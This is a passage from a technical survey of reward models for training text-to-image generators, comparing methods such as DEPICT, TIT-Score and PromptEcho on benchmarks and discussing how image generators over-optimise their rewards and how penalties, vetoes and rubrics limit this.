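Newer VLMs have narrowed the gap. Ramos and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3.5-27B. They included Soft-TIFA, which averages the probability of "Yes" over the questions instead of counting written answers, and their own method, DEPICT. The first three columns give the rank correlation with human ratings, and the last two give accuracy.

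| Score | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF-18K | Winoground (%) | NegBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSG | 0.549 | 0.673 | 0.594 | 44.5 | 34.7 |
| Soft-TIFA | 0.546 | 0.762 | 0.636 | 64.8 | 19.1 |
| VQAScore | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 | 75.5 | 84.7 |
| DEPICT | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 | 74.5 | 86.9 |

Soft-TIFA beats VQAScore on TIFA160 but loses to it on the other tests. The task in NegBench is to choose which of four captions fits an image, and many of the captions mention something that is absent. Soft-TIFA scores below the 25% expected from guessing because it always counts "Yes" as the correct answer. If a prompt asks for an empty street and the question is "Are there any cars?", a correct image gets a low score.

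DEPICT removes the fixed answer. The VLM answers each question twice, once from the image and once from the prompt alone, and the score for the question is the probability that the two answers agree:

$$a_k=p^{\text{image}}_k\,p^{\text{text}}_k+\bar p^{\text{image}}_k\,\bar p^{\text{text}}_k$$

Here $p$ is the probability of "Yes" and $\bar p$ that of "No". For a street with no cars, the probability of "Yes" might be 0.10 based on the image and 0.05 based on the prompt, with the remainder on "No". The question then scores 0.86, compared with 0.10 under Soft-TIFA. Questions that the prompt doesn't clearly settle count for less. DEPICT then averages the result with a VQAScore for the whole prompt.

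The agreement rule alone raised accuracy on NegBench from 19.1% to 88.3%. DEPICT clearly beats the best older method in correlation with human judgments only on GenAI-Bench, where its lead is small.

All these tests use fairly short prompts, for which Ramos and colleagues' language model wrote about five questions on average. They don't show how well the methods work on prompts that need 40 or 60 questions. Separate questions might have more of an advantage on those prompts, because VQAScore's single probability would have to cover much more. Separate questions would also take more compute. At 40 questions per image, one training iteration with 256 images requires 10,240 answers.

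### Question lists in training

Most work on question lists uses them to evaluate finished generators. *CapRL++* (2026), which is mainly about training models to write captions, also reverses its method to train image generators. The researchers prepare multiple-choice questions from each prompt before training. During training, a VLM answers them from the generated image alone, and its accuracy is the image's reward. The multiple-choice format avoids the bias towards "Yes", but the VLM can still get some answers right by guessing or choosing the most plausible option.

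This training improved two generators, FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.2 Klein, on UniGenBench. The largest gain was in rendering text, where FLUX.1-dev rose from 34.5 to 50.3. But the training prompts also came from UniGenBench, so the gain on other kinds of prompts may be smaller.

UniGenBench's prompts have few points to check, and a short list of questions makes a coarse reward. Five questions allow only six possible scores, so at least two of eight images must tie. Forty questions would allow 41 scores but would also produce more wrong answers. Rubric rewards extend the idea to written checklists of requirements.

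### Describing the image first

In Wang and colleagues' TIT-Score, a VLM receives the image without the prompt and is told to describe the image in one paragraph of 250 to 350 words, about the length of an LPG-Bench prompt. A text-embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, then turns the prompt and the description into vectors, and the score is their cosine similarity. A second version, TIT-Score-LLM, has a language model judge how similar the two texts are.

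The table shows how often each method chose the image that people preferred on LPG-Bench.

| VLM (pairwise accuracy, %) | Direct grade | Description, compared by embedding | Description, compared by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36.7 | 60.2 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.4 | 63.6 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 4.1 | 63.1 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.5 | 66.4 | 65.6 |

Much of the apparent gain over direct grading comes from the output format, because cosine similarities almost never tie. VQAScore at 58.2% and LMM4LMM at 59.2% are fairer comparisons. TIT-Score beat both with every VLM that Wang and colleagues tried, although the narrowest margin was 0.1 points. Better vision doesn't explain the differences, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL did slightly better with embeddings than the 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions.

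The language model that compares the texts matters more. With Qwen3-8B in that role, accuracy was only 53% to 57%.

For the kitchen prompt, the VLM's description might mention "several blue mugs on a round wooden table". Because the VLM doesn't have the prompt, no leading question can push it towards "Yes", but it also isn't told to count the mugs or mention the chipped rim. If the description omits a detail, the score doesn't depend on whether the picture shows it.

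The description can also include details that the prompt never mentioned, which may lower the cosine. The kitchen prompt has 110 words, so a 300-word description will include many of them. A lower cosine is useful if the extra detail is a second cat, but not if it is the pattern on the curtains. The embedding version also compresses each text into a single vector, so a small error among sixty claims can have little effect on the cosine, as with CLIP score.

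Wang and colleagues tested the method only for evaluation. In training, the VLM would have to write about 300 words for each of the 256 images in an iteration, far more than it would need for a grade or a short answer. If its text were sampled, the same image could also get a different score each time.

### How probable is the prompt?

PromptEcho, from April 2026, has the VLM write nothing at all. For each generated image, the procedure is as follows:

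1. Give the VLM the image and a fixed instruction $q$, "Describe this image in detail."
2. Put the original prompt where the VLM's description would go.
3. In a single pass, compute the probability of each token of the prompt, given the image and the preceding tokens.
4. Average the logarithms of these probabilities.

For a prompt $c$ with $|c|$ tokens, the reward is

$$R(x,c)=\frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{t=1}^{|c|}\log p(c_t\mid c_{<t},x,q)$$

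The reward is never positive, and a value closer to zero means a better match. In the kitchen prompt, the woman wears a yellow raincoat. The VLM might give the token "yellow" a probability of 0.6 if the raincoat in the picture is yellow, and 0.03 if it is red. The VLM needs no further training because it has already learned to predict text from images. Scoring the same image and prompt again gives the same reward, and two different images are very unlikely to tie exactly.

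Scoring a text by its probability given the image predates PromptEcho. Lin and colleagues describe VQAScore as an extension of VisualGPTScore, which used captioning models to compute such scores. According to Liu and colleagues, PromptEcho is the first method to use this measure to train image generators.

Many words are easy to predict without the image, such as "wall" after "leans against the far". This doesn't distort training, as one can see by splitting the reward into two parts:

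$$R(x,c)=\frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{t}\log p(c_t\mid c_{<t},q)+\frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{t}\log\frac{p(c_t\mid c_{<t},x,q)}{p(c_t\mid c_{<t},q)}$$

The first part measures how predictable the prompt is without an image. It is the same for all eight images in a group, so it disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group's average. Only the second part affects the advantages, and it measures how much each image changes the probability of the prompt's words.

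But the preceding words can also hide an error. If the bicycle is missing, the token "bicycle" should get a low probability. Once that word is part of the text, "with a wicker basket" becomes a plausible continuation whether or not the picture shows a basket. A missing bicycle may therefore lower the reward only a little more than one in the wrong colour, while checking a list of questions could turn up as many as seven errors for the missing bicycle. Unrequested objects may also have little effect, because the reward is computed only from the probabilities of the prompt's words.

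### One wrong word among 300

Averaging over the whole prompt makes the effect of each error small. Suppose a mistake in the image makes one token about 20 times less likely, as with the yellow raincoat. Its log probability then falls by about 3 nats (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm). In a prompt of 300 tokens, the reward changes by

$$\Delta R=-\frac{3}{300}=-0.01$$

A change this small can still guide training if the rest of the reward hardly varies. All images for one prompt share the same $|c|$, so dividing by it doesn't change their order, but it does affect how much each prompt counts, because Liu and colleagues subtract the group's average without dividing by the spread. The same mistake would count three times as much in a prompt of 100 tokens. Most of their training captions differ in length by at most a factor of two, which limits the imbalance.

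The other 299 tokens are the greater risk. Their probabilities also shift from one picture to the next with things like the light or the camera angle. If each log probability varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, their sum has a standard deviation of $0.1\sqrt{299}\approx1.7$ nats per picture. The picture with the yellow raincoat then scores higher than an otherwise equal one with the red raincoat about 89% of the time. At 0.3 nats per token, this falls to about 66%. Liu and colleagues don't report how much the probabilities vary within a group, so it is unclear how large the problem is in practice.

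A shorter target text reduces the dilution. In a separate experiment on posters for online shops, Liu and colleagues replaced the instruction with one to transcribe the marketing text, and used only the required text as the target. The share of posters with all text correct rose from 68% to 75% on 5,000 test cases. The judge, Qwen3.5-Plus, comes from the same developer as the VLM behind the reward and may share some of its errors. A similar check on the sign in the kitchen prompt would involve only a few tokens.

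### Training with PromptEcho

Liu and colleagues collected about 100,000 images and had Qwen3-VL-32B describe each one, using the same instruction as in the reward. They used these descriptions as the training prompts and did not use the original images again. The same VLM then scored the generated images. They chose this setup because every VLM has its own way of describing things, and the scoring VLM would assign a lower probability to a prompt in another style, whatever the image showed.

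They trained two open generators, Z-Image and Qwen-Image-2512, and tested them on DenseAlignBench, a set of 2,000 captions held out from the same collection. Gemini 3 Flash compared images from before and after training, shown in random order, and was told to judge only prompt following. For Z-Image, the trained version won 61.5% of the comparisons and lost 34.7%, a net win rate of +26.8 points. For Qwen-Image-2512, it won 53.3% and lost 37.0%, a net win rate of +16.2 points (the published percentages are rounded).

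The public tests use different prompts. DPG-Bench has long, dense ones, and TIIF-Bench has a short and a long version of each prompt.

| Test | Z-Image, before | Z-Image, after | Qwen-Image-2512, before | Qwen-Image-2512, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| GenEval, counting | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GenEval, position | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
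| GenEval, attribute binding | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| DPG-Bench | 86.90 | 87.92 | 87.32 | 87.49 |
| TIIF-Bench, short prompts | 84.91 | 88.50 | 84.89 | 85.50 |
| TIIF-Bench, long prompts | 83.16 | 88.94 | 83.25 | 86.46 |

Both generators improved on counting, positions and attribute binding, which CLIP score and the older preference models judge worst. The gains also carried over from captions of several hundred words to GenEval's short phrases. On TIIF-Bench, both generators gained more on the long prompts.

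Liu and colleagues also trained Z-Image with the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B as the source of the reward. The net win rate on DenseAlignBench was +18.3 points, compared with +26.8 for the larger VLM, and the GenEval score was 0.77, compared with 0.82. The larger VLM also scored higher on DPG-Bench and on TIIF-Bench's long prompts, but the smaller one scored slightly higher on the short prompts, at 89.08.

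Liu and colleagues conclude that larger VLMs give better rewards. However, both runs used captions written by the 32-billion-parameter model, so only the larger VLM was scoring text in its own style. By their reasoning about matching styles, this mismatch may explain some of the difference.

### How strong is the case for PromptEcho?

The comparison with InferScore is the best evidence for the method. Both runs used the same generator, captions and VLM, so none of these can explain why only one run worked. In the LongAlign experiments, training on long captions improved prompt following more than the reward did, but here the captions alone evidently weren't enough.

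The size of the gain is less certain. The test captions in DenseAlignBench come from the same collection as the training captions, and the same VLM wrote both in the same style, so a generator could improve partly by adapting to that style. On DPG-Bench, whose dense prompts come from another source, the gains were only 1.0 and 0.2 points. They were larger on the long prompts of TIIF-Bench, at 5.8 and 3.2 points, so the improvement isn't limited to Liu and colleagues' own captions.

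The judge on DenseAlignBench is another VLM. Gemini and Qwen come from different developers, which makes shared errors less likely, but the judge may still miss the same small details as the reward, such as a chipped rim. Liu and colleagues report no human ratings of the trained generators. They also don't report how often PromptEcho agrees with people on pairs of images, so its accuracy can't be compared with TIT-Score's 66.5%.

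The experiments also don't show that PromptEcho is a better reward than the older ones. Liu and colleagues criticise CLIP score and the preference models, but they did not train a generator on CLIP score, ImageReward or HPSv3 for comparison. In the experiment by Arena's researchers, a generator met fewer of its prompts' requirements after training on HPSv3 than before. That result supports the criticism indirectly, but the experiment used a different generator and different prompts. For a direct comparison, researchers would train the same generator on the same captions with each reward and have people check the images against each claim in the captions.

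Liu and colleagues also point out that the VLM cannot reason step by step in a single pass. If a prompt asks for three mugs, the VLM has to count the mugs in the image by the time it assigns a probability to "three". They add that the reward may fail where the VLM lacks visual expertise, as with fine details of photography or subtle errors in lettering.

The evaluation also doesn't show whether the images became less attractive, because the judge's instructions excluded aesthetics and realism, and Liu and colleagues report no separate measure of image quality. On DPG-Bench, the score for global image properties fell from 94.40 to 91.21 for Qwen-Image-2512, though it rose for Z-Image. A generator can also exploit a reward for prompt following. According to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, rewards for image-text alignment have their own biases and share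 a blind spot with aesthetic and preference rewards.

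## How generators exploit rewards, and what limits it

Researchers documented reward hacking in image generators well before PromptEcho, often calling it over-optimisation. In *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 separately on CLIP score, a similar score from BLIP-2, ImageReward and PickScore. When training went too far, the images looked worse and matched their prompts less well. Some lacked a requested object, showed the wrong number of objects or contained something the prompt hadn't mentioned.

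### A test on images from one generator

Kim and colleagues built a benchmark called TIA2 to test how reliable the four scores were. It has 550 short prompts, each with 50 images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. Three annotators judged whether each image matched its prompt, and the majority accepted 41.6% of the images. Because all the images come from one generator, the comparisons are more like those made in training than the comparisons in most reward tests are.

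The table shows the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen matching image scores higher than a randomly chosen non-matching one for the same prompt. Random guessing gives 0.5. TextNorm is the correction Kim and colleagues propose.

| Score (AUROC) | Mixed prompts | Counts, such as "four deer" | Two objects, such as "a bird and an umbrella" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 0.671 | 0.595 | 0.717 |
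| BLIP-2 | 0.683 | 0.565 | 0.613 |
| ImageReward | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.774 |
| PickScore | 0.747 | 0.731 | 0.785 |
| TextNorm | 0.788 | 0.807 | 0.844 |

ImageReward and PickScore beat CLIP score here, although they lost to it on prompt following in Zhang and colleagues' data. One possible reason is that Kim and colleagues used a much smaller version of CLIP than the one PickScore started from. Still, on prompts of a few words, even PickScore ranks a wrong image above a right one more than a fifth of the time.

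TextNorm compares the score for the actual prompt with the scores that the same image gets for altered prompts. For "two dogs", the alternatives might be "three dogs" and "three cats". If $c$ is the prompt, $c_1,\dots,c_m$ are the alternatives and $\tau$ sets how sharply differences count, the new reward is

$$r_{\text{norm}}(x,c)=\frac{e^{r(x,c)/\tau}}{e^{r(x,c)/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{r(x,c_j)/\tau}}$$

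Suppose the prompt is "three blue mugs". A glossy picture of four mugs scores 1.4 for that prompt and 1.5 for "four blue mugs", while a plainer picture of three mugs scores 0.6 and 0.2. The ordinary score is therefore higher for the glossy picture. With $\tau=1$ and "four blue mugs" as the only alternative, the new rewards are 0.48 for the glossy picture and 0.60 for the plainer one.

Kim and colleagues interpret the comparison as a measure of the reward model's confidence. The comparison also cancels any part of the score that depends only on the image, because that part multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by the same factor. TextNorm therefore removes the credit for good looks from the reward, much as CrossPairs removes it from the loss used to train a reward model.

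The TextNorm version in the table also combines ImageReward with PickScore, which accounts for most of the gain. Averaged over all prompts, PickScore alone has an AUROC of 0.764. Adding altered prompts written by a language model raises it to 0.780, and adding ImageReward raises it to 0.822. Random alternative prompts lower it to 0.641. Kim and colleagues also tuned TextNorm lightly on the benchmark's own labels, which probably raises its score a little.

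Annotators then compared images from the trained generators on 30 prompts. When training used only the highest-scoring images from a fixed set, the TextNorm generator won about twice as many comparisons on prompt matching as the generators trained on ImageReward or PickScore, with similar image quality. With reinforcement learning, the gain in prompt matching was larger but image quality suffered. Kim and colleagues suspect this is because their annotators mainly judged the match to the prompt. The cancellation would also lower image quality, since it leaves little reward for attractive images.

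For a dense prompt, TextNorm would need at least one altered version for each claim, or about sixty for the kitchen prompt. Changing one claim in sixty hardly changes a CLIP-based score, so comparing the scores would also be much less informative.

### What different rewards did to the same generator

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* compares different kinds of reward by training the same generator, Janus-Pro, on each for about 3,000 steps. It uses the versions with one and seven billion parameters. The rewards are HPSv2; GDino, which uses an object detector to check for the requested objects; and ORM, a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. The researchers also trained on HPSv2 and GDino together, and tracked several other scores throughout.

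| Training reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | HPSv2, aesthetic score | object detection, match to the prompt | vivid backgrounds, oversaturated colours |
| GDino | object detection | HPSv2, aesthetic score, image quality | bare scenes centred on the requested objects |
| ORM | ORM | HPSv2, aesthetic score, image quality | bare scenes centred on the requested objects |
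| HPSv2 and GDino | both, more moderately | no clear pattern | still oversaturated |

The oversaturation under HPSv2 matches what *Pref-GRPO* reports for a different generator. In the smaller Janus-Pro, the scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. The bare scenes under GDino also follow from what the reward measures, since a detector finds a mug more easily on an empty background, and morning light or a well-composed room doesn't raise the score.

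Training with each of the four rewards also produced distorted objects. Examples include bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. A detector can accept a distorted racket because it is usually still recognisable, and the distortion may have little effect on a score for general appeal.

To test this explanation, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but human annotators found visible distortions in only one. For each pair, a reward gets one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

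| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Distorted image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

With 202 pairs, chance can shift the accuracy by about seven points either way, so HPSv2 does no better than guessing. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", it scored the clean image 0.227 and the distorted one 0.290. ORM also scored the distorted image higher, and GDino gave both images 0.9.

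GDino, ORM and UnifiedReward instead often give both images the same score, which neither encourages nor discourages distortions. When UnifiedReward did score the two differently, it was right 78% of the time, close to the 81% of ArtifactReward, which the researchers built for this purpose.

### Real gains alongside the hacking

The researchers also tested the trained generators on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some general knowledge. GPT-4o scores the images, and consistency with the prompt counts for 70% of the total, realism for 20% and aesthetic quality for 10%.

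| Training reward | 1B model | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B model | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | not applicable | 0.469 | not applicable |
| HPSv2 | 0.359 | 0.380 | 0.451 | 0.488 |
| GDino | 0.329 | 0.382 | 0.469 | 0.494 |
| ORM | 0.370 | 0.396 | 0.485 | 0.512 |
| HPSv2 and GDino | 0.379 | 0.401 | 0.516 | 0.523 |

Every reward improved the smaller model, even on realism, but its images developed the faults described above. Hacking and real improvement can therefore happen in the same run, so a higher benchmark score doesn't rule out hacking.

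The larger model started from a higher level and gained less. Training on HPSv2 alone made it worse overall. Its aesthetic rating rose from 0.553 to 0.653, but realism fell from 0.547 to 0.475 and consistency from 0.434 to 0.416. A plausible explanation is that a better generator has fewer real faults whose correction would raise the score, so it starts exploiting the reward sooner.

### Exploits of newer rewards

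Newer rewards have been trained on far more comparisons, but generators exploit them too. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward called DiNa-LRM on about 800,000 pairs from HPDv3, the dataset behind HPSv3. DiNa-LRM starts from an image generator instead of a VLM. It scores an image's latent, the compressed form that a diffusion model decodes into pixels. This saves a lot of memory in training.

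They used it to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with reinforcement learning, and tracked PickScore as an independent check. Both scores rose at first, but PickScore later levelled off or fell. By step 780, the generator had begun adding people that prompts hadn't asked for, and it drifted towards an anime style unless the prompt specified a realistic one. On a dense prompt, an extra person contradicts no requested detail, so checking the sixty claims in the kitchen prompt could miss this exploit completely.

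*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour with a much larger reward model, a 27-billion-parameter VLM trained on about five million votes from Arena's public site. When FLUX.2-dev was optimised directly against this model or against PickScore, the reward kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell. The faults observed with preference rewards included unrequested, garbled text and a drift towards photorealism, even when the prompt requested a cartoon.

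Generated images drifted towards anime in training with DiNa-LRM and towards photorealism in Ban and colleagues' runs. Su and colleagues' sample image from HPSv3 training was also photorealistic, even though HPSv3 and DiNa-LRM learned partly from the same comparisons. The direction of the drift evidently depends on more than the human preferences in the data, so it would be hard to predict before training.

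The strongest evidence that generators hack HPSv3 is still the training run by Arena's researchers in which prompt following fell as the score rose. This fits the definition of reward hacking even without a conspicuous fault in the images.

### Possible exploits of question lists and PromptEcho

Among the observed cases, ORM is the most similar to these rewards. Like VQAScore, it uses the probability a VLM assigns to an answer, and training on it led to bare scenes and distorted objects. The rest of this subsection is conjecture based on how the rewards work.

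A generator could write a description of the objects into the picture instead of drawing them. If the kitchen wall carried a poster reading "black bicycle with a wicker basket", a VLM might give those words a higher probability, which would raise the PromptEcho reward. The VLM might also answer "Yes" when asked whether there is a bicycle. The garbled text that Ban and colleagues observed is different, because a VLM presumably can't read it as a description of the missing objects.

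PromptEcho's published results suggest that drawing the prompt's words as text in the image was not the main source of its gains. Z-Image also improved on GenEval, which relies on an object detector, and a detector is unlikely to classify the word "bicycle" as a bicycle. Longer training might still lead to this behavior. An evaluator could check for it by covering any lettering the prompt didn't request and recomputing the reward.

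A question list might also reward an object that is just recognisable enough to get a "Yes", such as a dark shape with two wheels behind the table. A generator trained on forty questions would then draw forty rough objects. The bare scenes observed under GDino are similar, but a dense prompt leaves less room for them because it also specifies the surroundings.

### Is a common target the cause?

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* proposes two causes of hacking. One is that prompts differ in the highest reward an acceptable image can reach. A picture of a crowded kitchen may never score as high as a simple portrait, however good it is. Methods that backpropagate a reward often minimise

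$$\mathcal{L}(x)=C-\sum_{k}w_k R_k(x)$$

where $R_k$ are the rewards, $w_k$ their weights and $C$ a constant target shared by all prompts. According to the paper, if $C$ is above the ceiling for a prompt, training pushes the image past that ceiling, where the score can rise only at the expense of quality.

However, the constant cannot be the cause. Its gradient is zero, so minimising $C-R$ is the same as maximising $R$ for any value of $C$. The useful part of the argument is that this kind of training never stops raising the score for a prompt, even when the image is already as good as it can be.

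The paper's solution is to set targets for each prompt. Before training, the generator makes 50 images per prompt, and the method drops any image if another scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. The remaining images form the Pareto frontier. Training then moves the scores of weaker images towards those on the frontier, using optimal transport to match the two sets of scores with the least total movement.

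The table shows how often Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo improved or got worse on several rewards at once. The rewards are CLIP score, HPSv2, and two models by Ba and colleagues, ICT and HP. ICT measures how fully an image depicts what the text describes, and HP scores the image alone.

| Training method | Better on ICT and HP (%) | Worse on all four (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 36.2 | 4.1 |
| Weighted sum of four rewards | 28.3 | 2.6 |
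| Separate ceiling for each prompt and reward | 28.3 | 6.7 |
| Weighted ceiling for each prompt | 29.8 | 3.5 |
| Full method | 48.0 | 2.4 |

Adding prompt-specific ceilings alone hardly changed the first measure and made the second worse, which suggests that their absence isn't the main cause. The full method does much better, but ICT and HP are also the two rewards it ends up training on, so the first column is biased in its favour. Ten annotators who compared images on 300 prompts preferred the full method to the weighted sum 79.6% of the time and to training on HP alone 61.3% of the time.

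The paper also proposes weak reward models as a cause, but states this as an assumption. It classes CLIP score and HPSv2 as weak, with accuracies of 60.3% and 72.9% in predicting human preferences, and ICT and HP as strong, with 87.6% and 88.5%. But the tests behind these figures include Ba and colleagues' own dataset, which favours ICT and HP. On recorded human choices alone, ICT was no more accurate than CLIP score.

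All four rewards damaged the images when training went on long enough. CLIP score produced pixelated textures and blurred detail, HPSv2 produced oversaturated colours and vertical stripes, and HP produced faulty edges. ICT caused the mildest damage, an overly smooth look without depth. Each reward caused the same kind of damage under different training methods. This supports the view that hacking follows systematic errors in the reward rather than random noise.

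### Penalties for drift and early stopping

Liu and colleagues found in their DiNa-LRM experiments that a KL penalty for drift and tighter limits on each update delayed reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Mixing in ordinary training on captioned images delayed it in ReFL. They report no measurements of either delay.

The penalty cannot correct errors in the reward. It may be better at preventing stripes or extreme colours, which the original generator rarely produces, than at preventing an unrequested person in the kitchen.

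Early stopping also leaves the reward unchanged, and it requires a way to decide when to stop. For each generator, Kim and colleagues kept the version whose images most often beat the original generator's according to the training reward, choosing the earliest if several tied. This can prevent some unnecessary training, but if the reward scores an exploit too highly, it will also overrate versions of the generator that use it.

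An independent score is a better signal if it misses different errors than the training reward does. PickScore revealed a problem in the DiNa-LRM run, but it did not reveal the loss of prompt following that HPSv2 caused in the *Pref-GRPO* experiment. The best time to stop training also varies between generators, as the runs with HPSv3 as the reward showed.

Simple statistics of the rewards don't solve this either. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* followed one prompt through a run in which human experts noticed damage from HPSv2 at step 200. Neither the average nor the spread of the rewards changed clearly at that point. The KL divergence of the rewards from a reference distribution jumped for all four rewards, so it couldn't identify the one responsible. By step 300 it had dropped back to around its earlier level for most of them, although the damage remained.

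### Combining several rewards

With several rewards, an exploit that raises one score may lower another. Combining HPSv2 and GDino gave better results on WISE than using either alone, at both model sizes. The combination still produced oversaturated images, because the gain in HPSv2 outweighed any loss the colours caused on GDino. Neither score reliably penalises distorted objects, so adding them together doesn't correct that fault.

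The choice of weights makes this harder. When *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* gave four rewards equal weight, training mostly optimised one of them: 83% of the images scored higher than the original generator's on HPSv2, but only 47% did on CLIP score. With the other weights the researchers tried, the share of images that improved on CLIP score never exceeded 50%.

Their own method can also remove a reward during training. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o compares sample images with descriptions and examples of the damage each reward typically causes. If it finds a match, the system drops that reward and returns to an earlier version of the generator. In the reported run, it removed HPSv2 at step 200 and went back to step 100, then removed CLIP score at step 600 and went back to step 500. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases.

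With this check added to the frontiers computed before training, the share of images that got worse on all four rewards fell from 7.2% to 4.3%. But the check depends on examples of damage from earlier runs, so it could miss faults that no one has recorded. Dropping CLIP score also removes one of the two rewards that measure how well an image matches its prompt, which would be a considerable loss if the prompts were long and detailed.

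### A reward for images without distortions

ArtifactReward adds a penalty for the distortions that the other rewards overlook. It uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B without further training and asks whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is the probability of "No" relative to "Yes":

$$R_{\text{artifact}}(x)=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

Its developers improved the question's wording automatically, using about 200 labelled images. In each round, a language model proposed new versions based on the cases that the current version got wrong, and the procedure kept those that best separated clean from distorted images. The final version mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and tells the VLM to ignore deliberate artistic effects.

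The accuracy of 0.80 on the 202 pairs may be too high, because *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* doesn't state whether those pairs were separate from the images used to refine the question. The training results are better evidence. Adding ArtifactReward raised the WISE total for every reward and both model sizes. With HPSv2, the smaller model's realism rose from 0.452 to 0.576, while its aesthetic rating fell from 0.612 to 0.547, probably because the colours became less intense.

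ArtifactReward penalizes visual flaws but doesn't use the prompt, so a flawless image of a kitchen gets full marks even if the bicycle the prompt asked for is missing. On the 7B model, training with HPSv2 and ArtifactReward gave a consistency score of 0.426, still below the 0.434 the model scored before reward training. Its higher total score came from realism and aesthetic quality.

It is also a proxy. A generator could learn to produce distortions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B fails to detect, or avoid hands and other difficult subjects to reduce the risk of a "Yes". The evaluations relied on automatic judges, which may share some of these weaknesses.

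### Rubrics and vetoes for known exploits

Ban and colleagues combine their preference model with rubric rewards, which score an image against a written checklist. One rubric covers faithfulness and uses the question-list method, with about 18 questions per prompt.

Another rubric covers things that should not be in the image, such as extra objects in a minimalist design. It applies only to strict prompts, meaning those that call for literal treatment. If someone asks for an Impressionist country road, an added woman or some flowers may be welcome. A language model decides in advance which prompts are strict, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 89.5% of 400 prompts. The kitchen prompt would probably count as strict, so this rubric could penalise the extra person that a check of the sixty claims would miss.

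The recipe also includes detectors for exploits found in earlier runs. A VLM can recognise garbled text from one image. To detect the drift towards photorealism, it compares the image with one the original generator made from the same prompt, since a single image may not show whether the style has shifted. It compares the two in both orders to reduce any bias towards the first or second image.

A detected exploit works as a veto. Let $z$ be the preference reward after subtracting the batch average and dividing by the batch's spread, and let $v$ be 1 if a detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. The preference reward becomes

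$$\bar z=z-v\max(z,0)$$

If an image has garbled text, a preference reward of 1.5 becomes 0, while a reward of -0.5 stays the same. Ban and colleagues give no bonus to images that pass, because the generator could exploit that too. For example, it might learn to leave out all lettering, including the sign in the kitchen prompt.

Ban and colleagues then add the vetoed preference reward to the two rubric scores with equal weights. They normalise each reward separately so that one with a large scale doesn't dominate the others. They also average the parameters of generators trained with different combinations of rewards, because these generators tend to have different faults.

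Vetoes block exploits that someone has already noticed. They don't improve the preference model's judgement of anything else, and each new exploit requires another detector. The faithfulness rubric does more because it adds information about requested details that the votes hardly contain. The recipe also tries to repair the preference model itself by randomly changing the brightness, contrast and saturation of its training images, so that it relies less on such features. Using that model directly as the reward still harmed the generated images eventually.

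The full recipe raised FLUX.2-dev from 1,133 to 1,202 points on Arena's public leaderboard. Under the usual Elo formula, that 69-point gain means the trained model would win about 60% of comparisons with the original. Ideogram-4 rose from 1,204 to 1,224, which corresponds to a win rate of about 53%. That gain is not far outside the margin of error.

These judgements come from real people, unlike most other evidence on remedies. But the preference model was trained on earlier votes from the same site, so the test favours what Arena's visitors tend to like. Their votes were only moderately related to prompt following in the earlier comparison of commercial generators, so the gain could come largely from better-looking images. The leaderboard result is also for the whole recipe and doesn't isolate the contribution of the rubrics or the vetoes.
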